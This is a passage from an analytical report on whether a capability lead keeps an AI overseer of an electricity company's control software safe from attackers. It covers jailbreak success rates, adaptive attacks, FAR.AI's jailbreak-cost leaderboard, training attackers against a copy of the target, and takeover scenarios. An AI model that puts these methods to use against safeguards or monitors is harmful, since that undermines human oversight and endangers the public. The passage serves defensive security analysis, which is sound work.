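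The curve describes one target, which scores 0.63. The evidence near a gap of −0.90 comes from pairing that target with weaker attackers, which score about 0.41. Anyone who applies the curve to a target that scores 0.80 is assuming that its developer trained it to refuse about as well as Alibaba trained Qwen.

That assumption matters more than the gap does. The table applies the curves of five targets to the same two gaps.

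| Target whose curve is used | k | b | Predicted success at gap 0 | Predicted success at gap −0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.05 | 2.83 | 94% | 73% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.54 | 1.23 | 77% | 46% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.18 | 0.30 | 57% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.45 | −0.43 | 39% | 15% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.18 | −4.15 | 1.6% | 0.5% |

For any one of these targets, a gap of −0.90 lowers the predicted success rate by at most 31 percentage points. Between equals, the choice of target changes it by more than 90. (No attacker in the study was as able as Gemini-2.5-Pro, so its figure at gap 0 is an extrapolation.)

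A developer who has measured the curve for their own model can use it to predict roughly how often a newly released, stronger attacker will succeed. Panfilov and colleagues make the same point, and recommend that developers retest deployed systems whenever a much stronger open-weight model appears. The developer can't use it to predict the success rate for a model nobody has tested, or for more than 25 tries. The curve also depends on which requests the attackers make. They did considerably better on a second set of 50, although the curves kept their shape.

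### How well the curve fits

R², the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for, averages about 0.64 across all targets on the logit scale and reaches 0.81 for the best-fitting ones. It is low for some of the models that most resemble today's, at 0.47 for OpenAI's o3 and for Gemini-2.5-Pro, and 0.44 for o3-mini. When attack success is measured in ordinary percentages, o3's R² drops to 0.29. Every attacker was weaker than these targets, so the data for their fits cover only one side of the curve.

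Four early models from Meta, the three versions of Llama 2 and the smallest version of Llama 3, are much harder to attack than their exam scores suggest. Llama-2-7B scores only 0.21, but its curve implies that an attacker would need a score of about 0.90 to succeed on half the requests. Against Qwen-2.5-72B, which scores three times as high, an attacker needs only about 0.30.

Panfilov and colleagues suspect that safety training explains this. Llama 2 is known for refusing even some harmless requests, and the small Llama 3 model appears to have been trained against attacks. The electricity company could make its overseer robust in the same way as Llama 2, but its engineers would then spend much of their time appealing against rejected changes. Meta's later models returned to the general trend, so a developer can also lose this protection from one release to the next.

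More recent comparisons give further reason to doubt that more capable models are more robust. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, models that reason at length before answering are far more capable than other models but about equally safe. On the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a ranking by the security vendor F5 Labs, the top model for security scores 98 out of 100 on security and 23 per cent on capability.

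### The forecast for human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues also used their results to forecast how well human attackers will do against future models. They gave the human attacker a fixed exam score of 0.898 and assumed that present methods of attack remain typical. As models pass that score, the gap turns negative and the predicted success rate falls. They conclude that human testers will become less effective and that automated testing will have to take over.

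The fitted curve implies that attacks succeed less often as the target becomes more capable relative to the attacker, but the success rate at any given gap is much less certain. The paper's forecast uses a median trend with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which leaves out the four early Llama models. The individual fits it lists for the same targets have medians of about k = 1.45 and b = 1.23. Against a target that scores 0.95, the forecast line predicts that people succeed on 11 per cent of requests, while the listed medians predict 53 per cent. Against a target that scores 0.99, the predictions are 0.7 and 9 per cent.

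The exam also becomes a poor measure near the top of its scale. A rise in score from 0.98 to 0.99 changes the gap as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.67, so a handful of faulty exam questions could noticeably change the forecast.

A year later, a determined team could still break leading models. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) describes covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. In spring 2026, its staff obtained a feasible plan for a serious attack from each of the four systems, in under 12 hours each. The tests involved only one scenario per system and provide no success rate to compare with the forecast.

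Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests that also draws on open competitions, counts 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people. About 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded, and about three-quarters of the people had no successes. The other 1,179 averaged 133 successes each. A safety argument has to account for these attackers, and a forecast for the typical person would not describe them.

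A fixed score also doesn't account for people's ability to learn. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a human tester who finds a trick on one request will try it on the next. An outside attacker in 2026 can also use an AI model for help, so the attacker's capability rises too.

### When the weaker side wins

The exam score is a proxy for skill at attacking, and it works because most models that are good at one thing are good at others. Scores in subjects such as psychology correlate with attack success more strongly than scores in the sciences and engineering, perhaps because persuading a model resembles persuading a person. Panfilov and colleagues warn that their framework may miss a weak model trained specifically to attack.

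Go provides the clearest case of such training. Competitive players often have Elo ratings, and the same S-shaped curve converts the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11, and a player rated 1,000 points below should win about one in 300. The program that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo in 2022 was far weaker than KataGo by ordinary standards and should rarely have beaten it, but it won nearly every game.

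The attacker trained by playing against a fixed version of KataGo and learning where KataGo went wrong. Any attacker that can freely query a copy of its target can train this way.

When Tseng and colleagues attacked three defended versions in 2024, most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the weakness the defenders already knew about. The defenders had blocked the examples they had seen without removing the weakness.

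Similar results followed for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are repeatedly adjusted to beat a particular defence. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original tests, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. People in a contest with more than 500 participants also broke every defence they tried. The protected models were no less capable than in the original tests, but those tests had used attacks that weren't designed to beat the defences.

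Panfilov and colleagues note that specialised attackers, which are trained against one target, often do poorly against newer ones. A company that replaces its overseer every few months would therefore force such attackers to start again, provided the new overseer doesn't share the old one's weakness. But different systems can share a weakness, since the Go attack also worked to some extent against other Go programs.

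### More tries and more computing power

Panfilov and colleagues count a request as broken if any of up to 25 tries succeeds. If the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker with a 73 per cent success rate after 25 tries would reach 93 per cent after 50. In the earlier example, doubling the tries would almost cancel the gap of −0.90, because an attacker as capable as the defender succeeds 94 per cent of the time with 25 tries.

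Real tries aren't equally likely to succeed, so the gain from more tries is usually smaller. If half of all requests have a 10 per cent chance of success on each try and the other half have a 0.1 per cent chance, 50 tries per request will break nearly all the easy ones and about 5 per cent of the hard ones, or 52 per cent overall. Ten times as many tries raise the total only to 70 per cent. The chance of breaking each request approaches 100 per cent exponentially, but hard requests make up a growing share of those still unbroken.

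Panfilov and colleagues review research that finds this slower pattern in practice. Success follows a power law, so each doubling of the number of tries brings a similar proportional improvement. More tries always help, but each further gain takes more tries than the last.

Small per-try success rates can therefore be misleading. In November 2026, Gray Swan put the chance that one try breaks the safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If tries were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 49 tries against the first and 12 against the second. Across the 24 models in that month's contest, the rate ran from 0.3 to 11.4 per cent. Under the same assumption, an even chance would take about 231 tries at the lowest rate and 6 at the highest. The lowest rate gives the developer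 more time to notice the attacker, but this helps only if someone is monitoring for attacks.

An attacker who can make many attempts doesn't need to know which ones are good. Panfilov and colleagues varied the model that judged an attacker's prompts during an attack. A better judge helped when only the most promising prompt counted, but made almost no difference when all 25 prompts counted.

More computation helps both sides. In the research the study reviews, targets that reason for longer before answering are harder to break, and attackers who use more computation to generate attacks succeed more often. In the formula, the defender's computation lowers b and the attacker's raises it. Better attack methods have a similar effect to more computation for the attacker. In the study's own comparison, stronger methods worked at larger gaps and made the curve steeper, so a newly published method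 can suddenly raise the danger without changing any exam score.

The earlier research suggests that additional computation helps the attacker more than the defender when the defender uses its share for adversarial training. The electricity company is also at a disadvantage because it has to run extra reasoning on every change its overseer checks, honest or not, while the attacker can search once and reuse whatever it finds.

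### FAR.AI's security leaderboard

The cost of a successful attack measures a model's resistance more directly than exam scores do. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI report, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated what it costs to find a universal jailbreak for leading closed models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

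They took 67 known building blocks, largely from public sources, and assembled them into 1,500 combinations. A computer chose 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester chose the other 500. They first tested each combination on a small sample of requests. They tested those that did well on a larger sample, and those that did well again on all 72 requests in the area.

| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
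|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200, if one exists |

For cyberattacks alone, the cost of breaking Grok fell to $24, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). All four models were their makers' flagships, but the cost of breaking them differed more than a hundredfold. Expertise also made a large difference. Against Grok, 77 per cent of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones, although both drew on the same building blocks.

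The $14,200 figure is a lower limit that partly reflects how long FAR.AI searched. If n candidates in a row fail, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in n would succeed. Timm and colleagues convert that bound into dollars, so a longer search that also found nothing would have produced a higher figure. The dollar amounts also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. These amounts are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

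The test may well understate the danger. Checked against human judgement, the automatic scoring missed about 24 per cent of successful attacks and wrongly counted only about 2 per cent of failures as successes. More importantly, Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, because running them on this scale would cost too much. Such attacks defeated most of the published defences in 2025. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI and worked on the Go attack, says in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

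Another test that month was less reassuring. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns of conversation and found no model fully resistant to requests about biological weapons. Success rates reached 88 per cent. A model can pass FAR.AI's test and still fail sometimes, because FAR.AI looked for a single attack that works on most requests in an area, which is harder to find than one that works occasionally.

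Even so, the two models that held show that defenders can make real progress. Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, such as input and output filters and monitors that read the model's reasoning. The immediate predecessors of both models also held. By contrast, random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5 than in the older Grok 4.3, although it no longer found any in biology.

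SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) comes close to separating the effect of safeguards from that of model ability, because its testers received the same underlying model with different protections. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. The versions with full production safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that also refused every request.

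### Attacks that a gap stops and attacks that it doesn't

A defender's lead in general ability protects best against attackers who rely on general ability themselves. These attackers, who include many curious users and amateurs, have not studied the system, get only a few dozen tries, and must devise their own prompts. Even against them the protection is only partial, as the 73 per cent in the worked example shows, and it disappears if the developer neglected the safeguards.

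A defender's capability lead offers little protection against someone who has trained an attacking model on a copy of the target, because that training supplies the one skill the attacking model needs. It also offers little protection against someone who reuses another person's attack, because doing so takes hardly any skill. Open-weight models are the most exposed, because their developers can't limit the number of attempts or detect them.

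For chatbot misuse, the weakest model often matters most, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can turn to Grok. But the electricity company's attackers have to break the particular overseer that guards its control software, so a weak model elsewhere helps them only if it makes them better at attacking that overseer.

Suppose the overseer scores 0.80 and the attackers' best model scores 0.62. If an engineer investigates after every 25 rejected changes, the gap may help the company catch the attackers before a change gets through. But if the attackers have their own copy of the overseer, they can test a million changes against it before submitting any, and the first one the company sees may work.

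## How can the required lead be calculated?

Attack success rates describe one moment, but a safety argument has to hold while attackers improve. To work out the lead it needs, a developer can compare two lengths of time, both counted from today. Let L be the available lead, the time until outside attackers can break the scheme. Let R be the time until the developer has built and deployed a stronger defence. Nobody knows L exactly, so the condition involves a probability:

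P(L > R) ≥ 1 − a

Here a is the risk of failure that the developer accepts, such as 5 per cent for the electricity company.

R is the total time the company needs to notice the threat, find a fix, test it and deploy it. Suppose, for illustration, that noticing takes a month, finding a fix six weeks, testing a month and deployment two weeks. R is then about four months.

A warning helps only if it comes before the first successful attack. The release of a stronger attacking model or a red team's first success could provide one. If the company learns of the flaw from a blackout, L has already run out, and a fast repair can only limit the damage.

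Deployment may be the easiest part to shorten. After two AI models completed a difficult simulated attack in December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted organisations to patch their software within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). But suppliers usually provide ready-made patches for ordinary software, while the electricity company would still have to train and test a new overseer before deploying it.

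### A worked example

The figures in this example are hypothetical. The company's best guess is that L is six months, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between three and 12. This belief fits a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of L follows the usual bell curve. Such a distribution suits a quantity that can't be negative and that people tend to misjudge by a factor rather than by a fixed number of months.

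The spread comes from the range. In a bell curve, 80 per cent of the probability lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle. The range runs from half the median to twice the median, so the standard deviation of ln L is

σ = ln 2 / 1.28 = 0.54

With R at four months, the scheme fails if L is shorter than four months. The distance of four months from the median, in standard deviations, is

(ln 4 − ln 6) / 0.54 = −0.75

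A bell curve has about 23 per cent of its probability below that point, so the scheme fails about that often, even though the best guess for the lead is 50 per cent longer than the time needed.

To reduce the risk to 5 per cent, four months must lie 1.645 standard deviations below the median. With the same spread, the median lead has to be

4 × e^(1.645 × 0.54) = 9.7 months

The required lead is therefore about 2.4 times R. The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of risk.

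| Accepted risk | Median lead needed if R is 4 months | Longest R allowed if the median lead is 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.3 months | 3.8 months |
| 10% | 8.0 months | 3.0 months |
| 5% | 9.7 months | 2.5 months |
| 1% | 14.1 months | 1.7 months |
| 0.1% | 21.3 months | 1.1 months |

Only the ratio of the median lead to R affects the result, so halving R reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead. The company has much more control over R than over the lead. If it started work on the replacement today instead of waiting for a warning, it would save the month spent noticing, and the risk would fall from 23 to 10 per cent. Instant deployment alone would reduce the risk only to 16 per cent.

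A more precise estimate of the lead would also reduce the risk. If the company could narrow its 80 per cent range to between 4.5 and eight months with the same median, the risk would fall to about 3.5 per cent.

The example understates the company's risk in several ways. It treats R as certain. If R were uncertain, with a median of four months and an 80 per cent range from two to eight months, and independent of L, the risk would be 30 per cent, and reducing it to 5 per cent would take a median lead of about 14 months. L and R may not be independent either, because a clever attack may both arrive early and take a long time to fix, which would raise the risk further.

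The example also assumes that the first fix works. The Go defenders blocked the attacks they knew about and then lost to new ones. If each fix has only an even chance of passing its tests, and each failure means starting again and taking another ten weeks, the chance that attackers succeed before the company has a working fix rises to nearly half.

The company must also succeed repeatedly. If it replaces the overseer every four months for two years, with an independent 5 per cent risk of failure each time, the chance of at least one failure is 26 per cent. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent, it would need a median lead of more than 14 months in every round.

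Finally, a lognormal curve gives almost no probability to the lead ending suddenly, for example through theft. If there is a 3 per cent chance of that within four months, the total risk can't be lower than 3 per cent, however long the median lead is. The bottom row of the table is therefore the least reliable.

### How long a follower with less compute takes

The worked example simply assumed a median lead of six months. One way to estimate the lead starts from compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Suppose an attacker has 1/k of the leader's compute, and better methods and data reduce the compute needed for any given ability by a factor of g each year. After t years, the attacker needs only 1/g^t of what the leader originally used. The attacker catches up when g^t equals k, so

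t = ln k / ln g

If the leader has ten times the attacker's compute and g is 3, the attacker reaches the leader's present level in 2.1 years. A hundredfold advantage gives the leader 4.2 years, because each factor of ten adds 2.1 years.

Estimates of g vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, all roughly 3 to 4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

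Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a capability level falls after someone has first reached it. Catch-up is the relevant rate for an outside attacker, because followers can train on the leader's outputs and know that the goal is achievable.

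Scher used models released between 2023 and 2025 to track how quickly the least compute needed to reach each of several levels of ability fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Overall, he expected a 20-fold decline over the following year, with an 80 per cent range from 2-fold to 200-fold. A critic argued that the method was unreliable because Scher's detailed results ranged from about 1 to more than 19,000. But the critic still forecast that the compute needed for one particular level would fall about 13-fold in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and found a median of about 10-fold and a range from 2-fold to 400-fold. It also describes the method as quite unreliable.

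Fortunately, the formula uses the logarithm of g, which makes these disagreements less damaging. This table gives the catch-up time in months.

| Leader's compute advantage | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 20 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 25 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| 100 times | 50 | 24 | 18 | 13 |
| 1,000 times | 75 | 36 | 28 | 20 |

Estimates of g that differ by a factor of twenty give required leads that differ by a factor of less than four, but that is still the difference between two years and seven months.

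The formula can also overstate the lead, because it holds the attacker's compute constant and attackers can buy more. If their compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for the largest training runs, g rises from 3 to 15 and the lead falls from 25 months to 10.

More importantly, the formula gives the time an attacker needs to match the leader, and an attacker may not need to match the leader. Suppose a model trained with a quarter of the leader's compute could find the overseer's flaw. An attacker with a tenth of the leader's compute would then need only 2.5 times its current compute, which takes ten months to reach when g is 3. If a twentieth of the leader's compute were enough, the attacker would already have what it needs.

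In other cases the formula understates the lead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. An earlier study had put the total gain over a decade at about 22,000-fold, but for very small models the gain may have been only about 20-fold. Most of the measured progress came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the transformer's advantage grows with compute. A follower with very little compute may therefore catch up much more slowly than the table suggests. Epoch AI finds the result persuasive but notes that the paper extrapolates from tiny experiments to models trained with about 100,000 times more compute.

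### Why leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread

In the catch-up formula, the follower reaches a level that the leader has probably already passed. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with two effects of falling training costs, counting savings from both cheaper hardware and better methods. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

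The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of any given ability. The performance effect is that everyone can train a better model with the same money. Both follow from the same improvement, so the leader gains from it too. A large company may discover an ability this year, a smaller one may reproduce it next year, and a group of hobbyists may do so some years later, when the large company will already have a better model.

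Efficiency gains can thus spread an ability widely without removing the leaders' advantage. Leaders may even pull further ahead, because they have tended to increase spending faster than others and can keep some discoveries private.

The two effects matter for different safety arguments. The electricity company's overseer has a fixed flaw, and finding it takes a fixed level of ability. The access effect brings more and more people up to that level, and the leader's newer models don't prevent this. The performance effect helps the company only if it uses the leader's newer models, for example to find the flaw first or to train a better overseer.

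Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to use their better models for defence, but think some abilities may favour the attacker so strongly that a better model isn't enough. They suggest that even with a very capable model of proteins, defenders might struggle to find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

The leader's advantage also shrinks when further improvement stops being useful. Software that recognises handwritten digits was more than 99 per cent accurate by the early 2000s, so extra compute gained the leaders little while others caught up. Something similar could happen with attacks, because once a model finds every flaw in an overseer, a better one can't find more. Leaders could still run far more copies of their models, which may be enough to check every change before an attacker does.

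For simplicity, the model assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. The last assumption is the most obviously wrong, because as soon as a developer releases an open-weight model, a hobbyist has the same ability as the developer. Compute also matters less for some specialised tools. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3, a language model from the same year.

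### Converting months into capability

A six-month lead is a larger capability gap when AI is advancing quickly. To convert a lead in months into a lead in capability, a developer needs a measure of capability that grows at a fairly steady rate. One such measure is the time a human expert would need for the longest tasks a model can complete reliably.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies this measure to hacking tasks and counts a model as reliable if it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Only three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months. If d is the doubling time in months, a lag of t months corresponds to a factor of

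2^(t/d)

A six-month lag then corresponds to a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, in task length. If the leader's models can reliably do tasks that take an expert an hour, an attacker six months behind can do tasks of about 25 minutes. With the older estimate, the same lag corresponds to a factor of only 1.7.

AISI's estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and other estimates are similar. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks from the results of METR, a research non-profit. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months by the research firm Lyptus. Across these estimates, a six-month lag corresponds to a factor of 2.1 to 2.8.

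The true factor may now be larger. After AISI's February estimate, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went well beyond the trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Its test could barely measure them because the longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, to keep results comparable. Without that limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a task length.

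Newer evidence suggests a sharp jump. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's two newest models broke into a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. This result doesn't give a doubling time, but it is a reason not to rely on a smooth curve for a scheme that one new ability could break.

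The same measure gives another estimate of the available lead. Suppose breaking the overseer takes a model that can do four-hour tasks, and the attackers' best model can do one-hour tasks. The attackers need two more doublings, which take 9.4 months at AISI's newer rate and 16 months at its older one. The company could also treat the first closed model to pass four hours as a warning, because many attackers use open-weight models, which were four to seven months behind the best closed models when AISI measured them in 2026.

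### Does faster progress make a lead worth more?

With a doubling time of 4.7 months instead of eight, the same six-month lag means a greater capability lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made a much larger claim of this kind in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He considered a gradual transition to advanced AI, like the Industrial Revolution but ten to 100 times faster, and asked whether a single project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of an advantage to take over the world.

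He judged from history that several great powers since the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the whole world as it stood 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, he argued, a lead of about four months to three years should give the same advantage as those 30 years. Leads of that size are common in technology.

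Kokotajlo then argued that the leader could keep such a lead. In his simple model, projects discover ideas and either publish them or keep them secret. The leader can use everyone's published ideas as well as its own secret ones, so it always has the most ideas available, even if the rest of the world discovers more in total. He estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would be able to take over.

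He later wrote that he had made a big mistake in this part of the argument by confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 120 secret ideas and its rivals gain ten a month, the leader is a year ahead. If the rivals start to gain 40 a month, the same 120 ideas put the leader only three months ahead.

He illustrated the mistake with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens with competing projects if each keeps all its ideas secret. If instead 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of the acceleration is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, so the distance grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks a lot. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period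 would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

The catch-up formula gives the same result. If the leader keeps ten times the attacker's compute while g rises from 3 to 10, the lag (the time the attacker needs to reach the leader's current compute) falls from 25 months to 12.

Paul Christiano raised a different objection when the post appeared. He argued that a project that keeps its ideas secret has less to sell, so it will fall behind in money and compute. But he accepted that a major world power might pull ahead.

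Kokotajlo stood by his claim that a short lead is worth more when progress is fast, and AISI's figures support him. But this is little help to a developer who needs time rather than relative strength. In the worked example, if attackers begin to improve twice as fast, the median lead falls from six months to three. If R stays at four months, the risk of failure then rises from 23 to 70 per cent. If AI also halves the time every part of R takes, the risk returns to 23 per cent. If AI halves the time for noticing and fixing but not for testing and deployment, which may depend on people, the risk is about 44 per cent. Faster progress therefore raises the risk unless the slowest parts of the defence speed up too.

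### How cryptographers choose key lengths

Cryptographers routinely plan for attackers who get stronger. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2001) sets out how to choose a key that should stay secure until a given year. The method needs four inputs: how long the information must stay secret, how much safety margin the user wants, how fast attackers' computers improve, and how fast the mathematics of code-breaking improves.

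For the margin, they take the Data Encryption Standard, with its 56-bit key, as good enough for commercial use in 1982. They then assume that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months. A key that is one bit longer takes twice as long to find by trial and error, so each extra bit gives the user another 18 months. Lenstra, in *Key Lengths*, turns this into a simple formula for ciphers in which both sides share one key. The number of bits needed until year y is

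56 + 2(y − 1982)/3

An 80-bit key was therefore adequate until 2018, and protection until 2030 requires 88 bits. Official standards are more cautious. For use until 2030, NIST sets a minimum of 112 bits and its French counterpart sets a minimum of 128 (Giry, 2020, *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*). NIST's extra 24 bits make the attacker's search about 17 million times longer.

Cryptographers start with R and then choose a key long enough to make L exceed it. This is practical because a longer key barely slows down this kind of cipher. The electricity company can train a larger overseer model or test for longer, but it can't say how many months of protection either would add.

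The method also depends on a hardness assumption, which is that a certain problem takes at least a certain amount of work, whoever attempts it. For a sound cipher with a b-bit key, the assumption is that nothing works much better than trying the keys one by one, which takes about 2^(b−1) attempts on average, or about 36 quadrillion for the Data Encryption Standard. An attacker needs only about 231 independent tries for an even chance against the most resistant model in Gray Swan's contest, which is roughly the protection of a nine-bit key. This comparison slightly understates the protection of a closed model, because its developer can block an attacker who keeps trying.

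AI safety lacks a hardness assumption partly because nobody has defined the problem precisely enough. A guess at a cipher's key is either right or wrong, but what counts as "a harmful change that the overseer approves" depends on what people consider harmful and on everything the overseer learned in training. Designers also build a cipher to be hard to break, then publish it so that others can attack the same design for years. Training instead selects an overseer for its accuracy on examples. Each new version may have different flaws, so even a long record of failed attacks on one version would reveal little about the next.

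The rate of improvement is also harder to predict. Lenstra points out that progress in code-breaking need not be as steady as progress in computer chips. He can leave code-breaking progress out of his calculation for ciphers of this kind because users can usually replace one that turns out to be weak. There are few alternatives to systems such as RSA, which depend on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, so Lenstra and Verheul assume that better mathematics halves the computation an attack needs every 18 months, on top of faster computers. Attacks on AI depend heavily on new methods, as the adaptive attacks of 2025 showed, but there is no long record from which to estimate a similar rate.

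A hardness assumption can fail too. Lenstra and Verheul warn that a single bright idea could make a popular system useless, as happened in the 1980s to a family of ciphers based on the knapsack problem. Their method is better than guesswork because it states every assumption, so users who disagree with one can change it and recalculate. A developer could do the same with g, the doubling time, each part of R and the accepted risk, but would need to revise the figures often. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, a group of five allied countries, warned that risk assumptions "can become outdated in months, not years".

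Lenstra and Verheul also do not assume that the best published attack is the best one that exists. They recount that in 1993 Mike Wiener presented a design for a million-dollar machine that could break the Data Encryption Standard in a few hours. After his talk, somebody offered him a similar machine, already five years old, for 85 per cent of the price. A developer who estimates the available lead from published attacks alone could also be wrong by five years.

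## How quickly do attack capabilities reach others?

An attacker whose AI model is too weak to find the overseer's flaw can wait until somebody publishes a better one. Researchers estimate that wait by taking a new open-weight model, finding the earliest closed model with about the same ability, and counting the months between the two releases. Most estimates from 2026 put the gap for hacking ability between four and seven months.

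### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

The most detailed comparison is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. It covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. AISI gave them 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking encryption. Eighteen of the tasks need a technical background but little knowledge of security. Of the rest, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience in security, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight suit someone with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

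GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had found lags of six to ten months in similar internal tests of open models from January to September 2025.

AISI also had the models attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, begins with the attacker already inside the network, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its time. V4-Pro's lag on this test was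 therefore more than seven months, outside AISI's headline range of four to seven months.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because the next step is beyond its hacking skill or because it loses track during a long operation. The simulated networks have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they are easier to attack than well-defended real ones. AISI did little to adapt its setup to the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimates them. The token limit on the short tasks seems to matter little, since the open models still matched the same closed ones when AISI allowed 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks.

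The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, reached a similar result by another method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who take exams of varying difficulty. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

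p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, which lets it place models from different years on one scale. As with Elo ratings, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. GLM-5.2 was close to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, a lag of four months, and close to GPT-5.2 in general ability, a lag of six months.

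### What an attack costs

The open models were also cheaper to use than the older closed models they matched. AISI's figures use the developers' advertised prices.

| What AISI compared | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One full run on the simulated network | about $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| One full run on the simulated network | about $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
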